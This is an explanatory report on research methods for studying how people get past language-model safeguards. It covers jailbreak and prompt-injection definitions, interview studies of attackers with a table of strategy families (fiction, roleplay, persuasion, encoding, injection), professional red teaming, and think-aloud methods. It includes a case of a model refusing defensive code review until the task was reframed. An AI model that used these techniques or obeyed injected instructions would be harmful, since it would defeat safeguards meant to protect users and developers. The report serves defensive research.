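# Studying how people defeat language model safeguards: interviews, think-aloud sessions, diaries and experiments

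## The activity and the questions researchers ask about it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. The companies that build these models train them to decline some requests and put further safeguards around them. ChatGPT brought the technology to a wide public in late 2022, and users soon began posting screenshots of conversations in which it answered requests it was supposed to decline. They got these answers by rewording requests, inventing pretexts, arguing or starting over. A small body of research now examines how people do this. It takes most of its methods from psychology and sociology, and it studies the user more than the model.

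### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a model from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. A product usually has several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around a model the company released in June 2026. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and replies and can block them. Staff also review past use for patterns of misuse. An outside attacker often has to guess which layer blocked an attempt and uses that guess to decide what to try next.

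In this report, a jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some definitions depend on intent instead. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts any attack that a user directs at a model to get around restrictions on its output, and *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in much the same way. The choice of definition affects any count of jailbreaks, because definitions based on intent include failed tries, which this report classes only as attempts.

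Informed people can disagree about what safeguards "should block", as a dispute in 2026 showed. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said that the model had refused to review code for security problems but had done similar work once the researchers presented the job as a repair. She considered this a defensive tool working as intended, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed. Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak that reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The company is more concerned about narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and most concerned about universal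 ones, which unlock a whole class. A researcher who wants to count successful jailbreaks therefore has to define success before the first session.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never uses the system, and the recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The hidden line can work because the model receives instructions and documents as a single run of text, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

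People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that NIST had classified one as a type of the other. NIST's 2025 edition treats both as kinds of direct prompting attack, and they can overlap, since a user may try to override a developer's instructions to get forbidden output. It helps for interviewers to ask for an example when they hear either term.

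Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures so that they can be fixed. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes and revises the attacks. In the setup NIST describes, one model attacks, another is the target and a third judges the replies. A single message can be part of both red teaming and a jailbreak, because the first term describes the purpose of an attack and the second describes its result.

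### Attacks in ordinary language

Anyone who can read and write can try to attack a language model and judge whether the attack worked, because the requests and replies are in plain language. Getting past a phone manufacturer's controls, by contrast, takes specialised knowledge. In their interview study *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) regard this accessibility as new in the history of computer hacking.

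Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to jailbreak GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, and participants who rated their own knowledge as low still often succeeded. That result may not hold for newer models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, outside organisations and the company's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anyone can still try to jailbreak a model, but how far a beginner gets depends on the model, so researchers have to measure it again for each one.

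### What a study may want to know

In an invented example, a bakery puts an assistant on its website and instructs it not to reveal the name of next month's cake. A visitor wants to know the name. Each message she sends to get it is an attempt. A session is a run of attempts by one person on one task, separated from the next run by a pause.

Her strategy is her general approach, such as framing the request as fiction. Her technique is the concrete way she carries it out, such as asking for a short story in which a baker unveils the cake. Researchers who ask what people tried are asking about strategies and techniques. Inie and colleagues draw the same distinction, though their "strategy" also includes a sense of when and why to use an approach. It is useful to treat that sense separately as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that an attacker uses to choose the next move. The visitor's heuristic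 might be to change the setting if the model refuses at once, and to keep the setting but ask for less if it refuses halfway through a reply.

Researchers also study how she reacts to failure. She might reword the story twice, drop it, pose as a supplier, then open a fresh conversation and go back to the story. This order of repeating, modifying, abandoning and restarting is her iteration pattern. Finally, researchers may ask why she started and why she stopped. For example, she may have started because she was bored on a train and stopped when it arrived. Inie and colleagues observe that the activity often has no clear stopping rule, and that people stop when the output seems good enough to them.

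Some of these things are easier to see in the messages than others. Strategy and technique are the clearest because they are in the text, though a reader can still misread them. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, sorted Reddit posts about ChatGPT and found many prompts so neutral in tone that only the user's surrounding comments revealed sarcasm or mockery. An iteration pattern is visible if the record is complete, in order and tied to one person, so it is broken when someone changes accounts halfway.

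A heuristic leaves almost no trace in the log. If the visitor drops her story after two refusals, she may be following a rule about two refusals, acting on a whim or using a friend's tip, and the log fits all three equally well. It doesn't include her motive unless she states it, and the only record of her stopping is the time of her last message. Ideas she had but never typed are missing altogether. Yu and colleagues learned of two such ideas only through a survey after the experiment, in which participants suggested strategies that had not been tested in the sessions. The researchers then tried both and found them weak.

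Researchers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, people or tasks that ended in success. The rate means little unless they state which unit they counted. If ten people each send the bakery's assistant twenty messages, and six of them get the name once each, the rate is 3 per cent of attempts (6 in 200), 60 per cent of people (6 in 10) and 100 per cent of tasks, since there was only one task and somebody completed it. Yu and colleagues scored every reply and reported two figures for each person, their best score and the sum of their scores. Someone who got one thorough answer can rank first by best score but lower by sum.

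### In what sense the activity is creative

Attackers often strike observers as creative. Psychologists' working definition of creativity, as Kim and Runco give it in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, is originality plus effectiveness. Other authors say novelty and usefulness and mean much the same. A convincing forgery of the Mona Lisa takes talent but is not original, as *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* points out. Pasting a well-known template from a forum is not original either, however well the template works. Effectiveness, which some psychologists describe as meaning to other people, separates creativity from what *The Language of Creativity* calls original nonsense. A prompt made of random syllables, for example, may be the first of its kind and still do nothing to get past a model's safeguards.

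A prompt may be new to the person who writes it, to the community of attackers or to the defender, and a prompt that is new to one may be familiar to another. Some of the novices in the experiment by Yu and colleagues arrived on their own at approaches that had long circulated online. Others presented the request as a way of protecting someone from harm, a pattern that the researchers had not identified in the 448 prompts they had collected from websites and forums. A developer may have blocked an approach before forum users discover it, or may learn of one only after it has circulated in private chats for weeks. Researchers who call a prompt novel therefore need to state what they are comparing it with.

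Effectiveness also depends on when it is judged. Under an older definition by the psychologist Stein, which researchers still cite, a group must accept the work as useful at some point in time. A prompt that worked on Monday and failed after an update on Thursday was therefore effective on Monday. Applied strictly, the definition excludes every original idea that failed, but researchers studying how people think need those failures as much as the successes.

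### Who the attackers are

Hobbyists attack models in their own time. Inie and colleagues found that much of this was motivated by curiosity and fun, along with worry about what the models might do. Professional red teamers are paid to look for failures on behalf of a company or a government. Independent security researchers fall between these two groups. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic announced a programme through which they could submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Companies also recruit crowdworkers, often through an online platform, and pay them to attack a model under set instructions. These workers may have no prior interest in the subject.

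Many other people never intend to attack anything. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so a programmer with a routine bug can be refused and reword the question. In a log, this may look just like the start of an attack. Other ordinary users trick a model for fun, which is one of six kinds of play that Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng identified.

Criminals want the output itself, for fraud or intrusion, and have strong reasons to avoid researchers. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed all described their own intentions as harmless, but the authors concede that participants were unlikely to volunteer anything illegal. Researchers have learned about the process overwhelmingly from people willing to talk about it, and largely have to infer whether criminals work the same way.

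### Why defenders study the process, and how

A collection of successful prompts becomes outdated. Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Inie and colleagues noticed the same problem on a smaller scale and add that techniques often become outdated sooner than strategies. Defenders also can't rely on banning known wordings because, as David C warns, an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. He also expects that attackers will have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed actions may expose it early, provided defenders know what that refinement looks like.

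Knowing how someone developed a jailbreak also helps researchers judge its severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring severity partly by how much human effort an attack takes and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Researchers cannot tell from a successful prompt alone how many attempts its author needed.

It is plausible that attackers' ways of thinking outlast individual prompts, but the evidence is thin. Inie and colleagues point out that later catalogues of attacks largely overlap with the one they drew from interviews in the winter of 2022–23. However, those catalogues appeared within about two years of theirs and cover models that predate the much stronger safeguards of 2026.

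Researchers use several methods to study how people defeat safeguards. In an interview, attackers describe what they do and why. In a think-aloud session, they say what they are thinking while they work, and in stimulated recall, they explain their thinking afterwards while reviewing a recording of the session. In a diary study, they note their attempts and reasons over days or weeks. In observation, the researcher watches attackers work in their usual setting. In a controlled experiment, researchers give many people the same task and vary the conditions, such as whether they may use an AI assistant. Researchers also analyze message logs of attempts, usually without the attackers' explanations. Others compare people with automated red-teaming programs on the same target to find out what each can do that the other cannot.

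## Interviews with people who attack language models

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, people had no agreed name for making it misbehave, and researchers knew little about how anyone did it. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people that month and in January 2023, and published the results in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025. They held long, loosely structured conversations. A questionnaire would have worked poorly because its writer needs to know the likely answers in advance.

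Inie and colleagues wanted to define the practice of attacking language models, learn why people took it up and describe their strategies. They used grounded theory, which builds a theory from interview data instead of testing one fixed in advance. The researcher looks for a core category, the phenomenon to which everything else in the data relates, and organizes the rest around it: what leads people to it, what they do, which circumstances shape their choices and what results.

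### Choosing whom to ask

Grounded theorists can choose people for what they know (purposive sampling) and ask each person to suggest others (snowball sampling), so they do not need a random sample. Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaking on Twitter, Discord and Slack, and ended every interview by asking who else to talk to. The 28 interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Few were women. The researchers suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, but only four of the twelve people they approached who were not men agreed to take part, so reluctance to give an interview accounts for part of the imbalance.

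Researchers using this method stop at saturation, the point where further interviews add little to the categories they already have. The team judged that they had reached it after 28 interviews. One participant thought the whole scene came to perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who kept ending up in the same group chats. People who swap ideas every day will soon repeat one another to an interviewer, and snowball sampling makes this more likely because participants recommend people they know. Saturation at 28 is therefore decent evidence that the team had heard most of what this circle could tell them that winter, but it is not evidence about people who work alone and post nothing, or about criminals, who were unlikely to come forward.

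### The interview guide and the live demonstration

The interviews took place over video and lasted about 57 minutes on average, for a total of 1,603 minutes. Inie and colleagues printed their interview guide in the first version of the paper, from November 2023. After an introduction and questions about age, occupation, gender and education, the interviewer asks what the interviewee calls the activity. Later questions have a blank for that word. The interviewer then asks for an example and asks what a success looks like, what happens when an input fails and how the person records results. The interviewer also asks people to imagine a toolbox and list what is in it, and in a follow-up, to suppose that none of the tools work. The guide marks two questions to be asked slowly and, near the end, includes a reminder to stay silent for a while after the answer.

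Interviewers changed the order and wording of their questions during each interview. They did not reveal the aims of the study until a debriefing at the end, which often led to new topics.

The original guide did not include a demonstration. After the first interview, the authors realised that the conversation would go much better with concrete examples in front of them. From then on they asked people to share their screen, attack a model live and talk through what they were thinking. They were after tacit knowledge, the kind that skilled people use without being able to describe it when asked cold. The visitor to the bakery's website, if an interviewer asks how she works, may only answer that she tries different things. If the interviewer watches her drop a story after one sentence of refusal, there is something definite to ask about. (Psychologists disagree about how well people can report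 their own reasoning even then.)

Changing the interview guide partway through a study is normal in grounded theory, where analysis begins with the first interview and shapes the later ones. Inie and colleagues used techniques, people and forums that came up in early interviews as prompts in later ones. As a result, participants did not all answer the same questions, which limits what researchers can count afterwards.

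### From transcripts to a theory

Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and the authors did the rest by hand in three stages.

In open coding, researchers attach short tags to any passage that seems to matter, without working from a fixed list. Suppose the bakery visitor says, "It wouldn't finish the story, so I moved it to a wedding." A researcher might tag the passage "fiction", "changing the setting" and "reacting to refusal". Two authors tagged three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join them as an analyst and co-author because they valued his knowledge of certain social questions. The three divided up ten more interviews and tagged another two together while agreeing on what the tags meant. The first author tagged the last 13 alone. In total, they applied 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages. The tags range from "obsolete attacks"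 to "mindblown", and the authors call them messy.

In axial coding, researchers group the tags and work out how the groups relate. "Fiction" and "changing the setting" would both go under approaches, and the researchers would then ask what leads to these approaches and what follows from them. Inie and colleagues sorted their 265 tags into 16 groups, plus one for leftovers. In selective coding, researchers choose the core category, return to the transcripts and decide what belongs in the final theory. Inie and colleagues named their core category "LLM red teaming" and gave it five traits: people seek the model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, depend on one another's efforts and have an "alchemist mindset".

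Including an interviewee on the team that sorted the interviews added inside knowledge, but it also let one participant help interpret what the others said. The researchers tagged only five of the 28 transcripts jointly, and a single reader tagged each of the other 23. They describe discussing and aligning their tags but don't report how often separate readers agreed. Some of the five traits also partly reflect the study's design. The researchers were interested in manual attacks from the start and recruited people who shared their results in public, so they were unlikely to find people who worked alone and automated their attacks. Their view of what mattered in the interviews also changed. The 2023 version listed "vanilla attacks" as one of the traits, while the published version, based on the same interviews, has "non-malicious" in its place.

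### Five families of strategy

To build their list of strategies, Inie and colleagues went back to 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool". They took notes on each, drew up a list of names, separated concrete techniques from broader strategies and then reread the passages to check the fit. Most of the technique names come from participants, but the researchers named the 12 strategies and five families.

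| Family | Strategies | What the attacker works with |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | The form of the text, such as computer notation, commands that override earlier instructions, or a change of tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Moves that work on people, such as distraction, or naive questions meant to bring out a model's biases |
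| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | An imagined setting in which the usual rules do not apply |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | Familiar genres, plots and characters |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | The way models operate, for example that replies vary from one try to the next |

The difference between possible worlds and fictionalizing is small. A bakery visitor who asks for a short story about a baker is using a genre, which counts as fictionalizing. If she describes a town where the law requires bakers to announce every cake a month ahead, she has invented a world with its own ethics, and the authors would class her request under possible worlds. Prompt injection is one of the twelve strategies. The authors use the term mainly for a user overriding a developer's instructions, so a hidden line in a job applicant's CV would fit the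 table less well.

The study counts 35 techniques, but one appears under two strategies, so there are 34 different names. This matters little, but the totals depend on how the researchers sorted the techniques, and another team could reach different totals from the same recordings. The researchers do not claim that the list is complete, and they did not measure which strategies worked best.

Some participants combined strategies deliberately. One described a grid with 10 or 20 approaches along one side and characteristics such as gender, age and ethnicity along the other. Working through the cells would show whether a model failed more often on one subject than on another. Most of the others worked far less systematically.

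### How attackers describe what they are doing

A reader with enough chat logs could probably have assembled a similar table. The interviews add what the attackers thought was going on.

Inie and colleagues collected and grouped the metaphors that participants used for language models. Participants most often talked about the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. The second most common metaphor was an object in space, which one can push into a corner. Others talked about steering the model like a vehicle, bending it like a material or invoking it like a deity, or described morality as "baked into" it. Inie and colleagues cite research showing that metaphors can influence reasoning unnoticed, but they did not check whether participants' metaphors matched their strategies, for example whether people who pictured a wall looked for a gap while people who pictured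 an object pushed a little harder with each message.

The participants had no common name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and two jailbreaking, and many used several terms. They also used at least 18 other names, including scrying and spellcasting. The magical vocabulary is partly a joke, but the researchers also see it as a way of coping with a system that nobody in the interviews could fully explain. Someone with an alchemist mindset mixes things, sees what happens and distrusts simple explanations of why it worked. One participant said that talking about magic helped people stay honest about how little they understood.

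The same participant rejected the image of a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and offered a "pile of powders and potions" instead. The toolbox image came from the interviewers' own guide, and it shows how a question can shape the answers. Other participants who spoke of having a toolbox may have been describing how they worked or politely accepting the interviewers' image. Another participant, by contrast, claimed a fair amount of intuition about what a model could do and could often tell at a glance which techniques would work.

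Curiosity, fun and worry drove most participants. One described a kind of trance of trial and error in which he spent an hour or two on something he had never really meant to try. Another wanted to show the public that the head of OpenAI did not have his systems under control. There were also outside rewards. Some people did this for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and one recalled a post that about 100,000 people saw. The study distinguishes these motives from goals, the specific results that people try to get. One participant said that finding something worth doing was much of the problem, and that ideas came as soon as somebody set a goal. Researchers who give every participant a task therefore leave out the step of choosing a goal, which hobbyists have to do for themselves.

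Participants shared ideas freely. They compared the exchange to improvised theatre, since one person posts something odd and others adopt it or build on it. One blogger was anxious for the interviewers to know that most of the examples in a much-read post had come from other people. Even members of a professional red team copied what people were doing on Twitter, after finding that their method, which came from academic work on earlier kinds of AI, did not work on systems that produce text. A log can identify the account that sent a technique, but the person using the account may have recently learned it from a stranger.

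Few participants could have reconstructed such a history, because most kept no orderly records. One had notes in his head and in scattered documents, "kind of a jumbled mess". Another used phone notes and threads on a programming site. Many thought they should keep better records. One participant did keep a spreadsheet that scored models against each other, and hoped to cover a hundred of them. The lack of records is a problem for interviewers because accounts of past sessions rest mostly on memory, and people presumably remember a success better than the failures before it.

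Finally, people planned very little. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and improvised as they went. The paper calls this reflection-in-action, a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. Each move is both an exploration and a test of a hunch. One participant explained that once a model has introduced werewolves into a story, the original plan is lost, and the only remedy is to go back to a point before the werewolves. A log would show, at best, that somebody abandoned a conversation and restarted it, but not why.

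Some participants checked whether their attacks worked by trying them on systems they had set up themselves. When an attacker tries to extract a hidden instruction from someone else's system, the model may make one up, and the attacker cannot tell. These participants wrote the hidden instruction themselves, so they could compare it with the model's reply.

### Reading a study that avoids numbers

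Inie and colleagues mostly use words instead of numbers to report how many of their 28 interviewees expressed a view. "Most" means more than 14, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means 4 to 6 and "few" means 2 or 3. No word covers exactly 14. "Many" can mean as few as a quarter of the interviewees.

They give two reasons. The first is that interviewers know only what people express, so they can't count how many people thought or felt something. The second is that the study aimed to discover ways of attacking models. One person using a method is enough to show that it exists, and unusual cases are as interesting as typical ones.

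Both reasons are good, and the flexible guide strengthens the first, because a participant who never mentioned keeping records may not have been asked about it. Readers might also take a figure such as "6 of 28" to mean 21 per cent of all attackers, which would be wrong. The second reason is sound for claims that something exists. A defender can conclude that skilled people were using each of the 12 strategies in the winter of 2022–23, which is enough to justify testing for them.

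Readers can't conclude from the interviews that fiction was more popular than persuasion, that either worked better, or that an approach missing from the table is rare. Most participants were driven by curiosity, fun or concern, but this finding can't be extended to attackers in general because the authors sought out enthusiasts. Words like "most" make this easy to forget because they sound like measurements. The authors do count some things, such as the names for the activity, and those counts are useful because they show how little agreement there was.

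### What has lasted since 2022

Inie and colleagues knew that they were studying attacks at one point in time. Companies were blocking attacks from week to week during the interviews, and by publication many of the techniques that participants had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. But the researchers expected what they describe as the fundamental cognitive processes behind the attacks to remain relevant.

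They regard the overlap with later catalogues of attacks as confirmation, and it does suggest that the same kinds of prompt kept appearing. But people can compile such catalogues from prompts alone, so the overlap doesn't show whether attackers still think like alchemists or decide what to do halfway through an attack.

One participant predicted that attacks exploiting real uncertainty about what is appropriate would outlast blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. The 2026 dispute over Fable 5 fits this guess fairly well, since it was about whether the model should have refused to find software flaws so that they could be repaired. The same participant wondered whether prompt injection was already finished by late 2022. It was still a problem in June 2026, when Willison quoted researchers who expect defence against it to remain "whack-a-mole" unless models can properly identify who is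 speaking in the text they receive.

New interviews are needed to find out whether attackers still think the same way. Researchers have done several since, but mainly with people who test models as part of a job, a research project or an organised event.

### Testing as a job

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then by snowball sampling. The participants included employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Two coders produced 266 codes in 31 categories, and the team used a scheme from media studies to separate the influence of individuals, organisations and technology. They looked for themes and did not try to build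 a full theory around one core category.

The obstacles these testers faced had less to do with the model than with their coworkers, a problem Ren and colleagues call organisational resistance. Companies often brought in the red team after they had built the product, when a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win. When another team found that it could pause an AI weather-prediction system's sensors, the leadership was furious and ordered it to stop.

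They also describe inertia. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where the training suggested them, and became more predictable. One manager, assuming the engineers would have fixed anything already documented online, told an outside expert to leave it out and use his imagination. The researchers point out that this instruction discourages people from testing known weaknesses thoroughly, even though it sounds like encouragement to be creative.

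Their third obstacle is "mediocracy", or settling for the minimum. An expert testing a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry and would aim to be second least.

These accounts suggest that attackers don't always stop because the output seems good enough. An employee may stop because the boss is annoyed, and the log would look the same in either case. The comparison to an alchemist also fits less well for someone who checks a keyword list all day and has little chance to experiment. The hobbyists freely reused each other's ideas, whereas the outside expert had instructions to avoid published ones.

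Some findings do carry over, such as the use of role play, which Ren and colleagues report. They also report flooding a system with data and contaminating the data it relies on, strategies that do not really fit the five families because those describe conversations with a model. Manual work persisted too. Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or badly suited to the job. One of the exceptions used ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method.

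Interviews with 17 people in one country can't show how often bosses give such hints. The keyword list also reflects Chinese regulation, and testers elsewhere may face other pressures. But a researcher would struggle to learn about the hint without talking to the person who received it.

### Public events and the meaning of the exercise

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events in 2023 and 2024. The researchers began at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where members of the public queued to attack AI models. They repeatedly found confusion about what red teaming was supposed to include when they talked to people in the line and hallways, so they made that confusion the subject of their study. The other two events were a session for experts on election misinformation and a public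 event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

They too used snowball sampling and a grounded theory approach, but they checked the coding differently. Team members first coded transcripts of their own choosing and discussed disagreements at weekly meetings. From the patterns they noticed, they wrote a codebook, a list of categories for labeling what participants said. Each transcript then went to a different team member for a second round of coding. Every interview therefore had at least two readers, whereas only five of Inie and colleagues' interviews did.

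Six of the 26 interviewees are listed as having taken part in one of the events, and most of the others were industry practitioners, academics and governance specialists, so the study is more informative about why organisations hold such exercises than about what people do after a model refuses a request. Singh and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed about what counts as problematic behaviour and who should define it. They also observed that public events taught participants how these systems fail, but let them test only systems that companies had already built, with no say in those still under development. In a study of attackers at such an event, the organisers have therefore already chosen the target, the time and often what counts as a success.

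### Interviews published in 2026

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts that researchers use to test models. They searched two large public repositories, identified 107 suitable people, ranked them by how often others downloaded, starred or cited their work, and invited 76 in batches until they judged that they had reached saturation. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, and three agreed.

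The researchers explain that they interviewed people instead of just watching them work because companies keep red teaming confidential, academics usually do too until they publish, and an observer can see a choice without learning the reason for it. They also recognized that interviews are prone to what they call idealized recall, in which people describe how the work should have gone. To counter this, they read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and asked about specific decisions in them. A published dataset gives the interviewer and participant something specific to discuss, as the live demonstration did in 2022.

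Unlike Inie and colleagues, they report counts. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. The counts are accurate for this sample but should not be generalized, because the authors chose people for their visibility.

Some participants became interested by watching the kind of people who took part in the 2022 interviews. One had seen Reddit users share what they had got out of ChatGPT, and another had found a forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. But attitudes to the craft had changed since 2022. One participant with a background in machine learning did not much like work that was "all about rewriting prompts", because he felt that it contributed little technically.

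Nineteen of the 22 studies covered single-message attacks, and only three covered conversations of several turns. Yet the attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed described escalating gradually, distracting the model and rescuing a story that had gone wrong, all of which take a series of messages. A dataset of single prompts, however large, would therefore miss much of what they described.

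## Think-aloud sessions and how they are coded

Participants in a think-aloud session say what they are thinking as they work, so the researcher can record their thoughts in the order they occur, alongside the messages those thoughts led to. Interviews about past jailbreaks depend instead on what people remember.

Psychologists developed the think-aloud method decades before ChatGPT to study how people solve puzzles and play chess. They have argued ever since about whether people know their own thinking well enough to report it, and whether talking changes it. Both questions also apply to studies of jailbreaking. If talking makes people better at getting past a safeguard, or makes them give up sooner, the findings will be accurate only for people who think aloud.

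### Which thoughts people can say aloud

The theory behind the method comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In their model, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, perhaps four, and can lose them within seconds once attention moves elsewhere. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to retrieve something from it before reporting it. People can therefore say what is in short-term memory at that moment, but they cannot report steps that never passed through it. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can mention the 315 she gets on the way, but someone adding 3 and 4 can only say 7, because the answer comes from memory in one step.

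Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speaking. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they have to put an image or an impression into words. At Level 3, they have to pick out thoughts of a certain kind or come up with information they were not attending to, such as the reasons for what they did. Much of an attacker's thinking is probably about wording, so a good deal of it should be Level 1. A sense that the last refusal sounded half-hearted would be Level 2, and an answer to "Why did you choose a story?" would usually be Level 3.

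According to the theory, speaking at Level 1 does not change how people think. Speaking at Level 2 may slow them down, but they should still have the same thoughts in the same order. Speaking at Level 3 can change what they think, because someone who has to give a reason often has to work one out first, and can then use it to choose the next move.

Ericsson and Simon cited experiments to support this. Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they learned which features of pairs of letters mattered, while 20 others did the task in silence. The talkers solved as many problems but took about 50 per cent longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked silently at another university. Both groups explored much the same paths, including dead ends.

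Gagné and Smith found that people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, in fewer moves when they had to state a reason for each one. They also did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey found the same reduction in moves when people gave their reasons only in their heads, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

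In Ericsson's experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who talked made more moves on the first few puzzles than people who worked silently, and the silent group seemed to plan further ahead. But the silent group entered its moves on a keyboard, while the others told the experimenter which tile to move, so it is unclear whether talking caused the difference.

In jailbreaking research, asking participants for explanations risks making them better attackers than they would otherwise be. The slowdown also matters if a session has a time limit. Someone who would send 30 messages in an hour would send only 20 if each took 50 per cent longer.

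### Running a session

The researcher first needs a task that brings out the thinking being studied and that people can do while talking. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that a chess player who thought aloud during a match would reveal the plan to the opponent. The psychologist de Groot avoided this by showing players positions from unfamiliar games and asking for the best next move, with no opponent present. This is less of a problem for a person typing to a chatbot, which receives only the typed text, but a voice assistant would also hear the person thinking aloud.

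The participant then warms up on an unrelated task. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head, which produces the kind of fragments the researcher wants, such as "carry the 2" and "let's see". Many people, especially students, assume they should explain themselves to the listener. The warm-up gets them used to putting the task first and letting their words come out unfinished.

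The instructions for the real task are short. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) told people to say whatever crossed their minds and added, "Try not to plan what to say". When someone was silent for more than 15 seconds, the experimenter prompted them to go on talking. A good reminder is neutral, such as "keep talking". "What are you trying now?" asks for a description, and "Why did you drop the story?" asks for a reason and shows the participant that the researcher found this interesting. With a chatbot, the researcher also has to decide in advance whether time spent reading a long reply counts as silence.

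Software records the participant's screen and voice on the same clock so the researcher can match each remark to a message. The screen recording also captures text the participant types but deletes before sending, which a message log normally lacks.

After transcription, the researcher splits the talk into segments small enough to take one label each. Suppose a participant reads a refusal and says, "Nope. Okay, story. Guard in a castle." That could be one segment, since it all leads to one message, or three: a reaction to the reply, a choice of strategy and a choice of technique. The manual *The Think Aloud Method* treats the choice of segment size as part of constructing the coding scheme. Small segments suit a study of heuristics because they keep the reaction separate from the choice that follows it. For a study of iteration patterns, one segment per message is usually enough.

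The researcher also writes a codebook, ideally with a definition, an example and an example that almost fits for each category, and tries it on a few transcripts that are left out of the results. Two people then code the rest independently and compare their labels. Ericsson and Simon add a task analysis, in which the researcher works out the different ways a person could do the task. This is needed because people don't say everything they think. If a participant goes from a refusal straight to a well-chosen new message and says only "hm", the researcher needs to know which intermediate steps were possible before guessing which she took.

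Coders also have to be careful about what they infer from silence. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Duncker's warning that a protocol, the record of what someone said, is reliable "only for what it positively contains". If a participant never mentions a developer's filters, the coder can record that omission but can't conclude that the participant never thought of them.

### Stimulated recall

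In stimulated recall, the participant works in silence and afterwards comments on a recording of the session, which she or the interviewer can pause at any message. This lets her attack the model at her normal speed and without interruption.

The drawback is that the participant now depends on long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item there takes about eight to ten seconds of processing, so a passing idea may leave nothing to recall. They also expect people to mix up similar episodes, and a jailbreak session may consist of forty similar messages, each followed by a similar refusal. When memory fails, people tend to fill the gap by inference. The recording makes this easy, because the participant can look at her message and work out a sensible reason for it, just as a stranger could. By then she also knows which message worked.

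*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared the two approaches on a decision task. People who talked while deciding produced more codable segments than people who reported afterwards, and their reports revealed more about the steps leading to the decision. Its retrospective reports may differ from stimulated recall with a screen recording, which helps people remember more.

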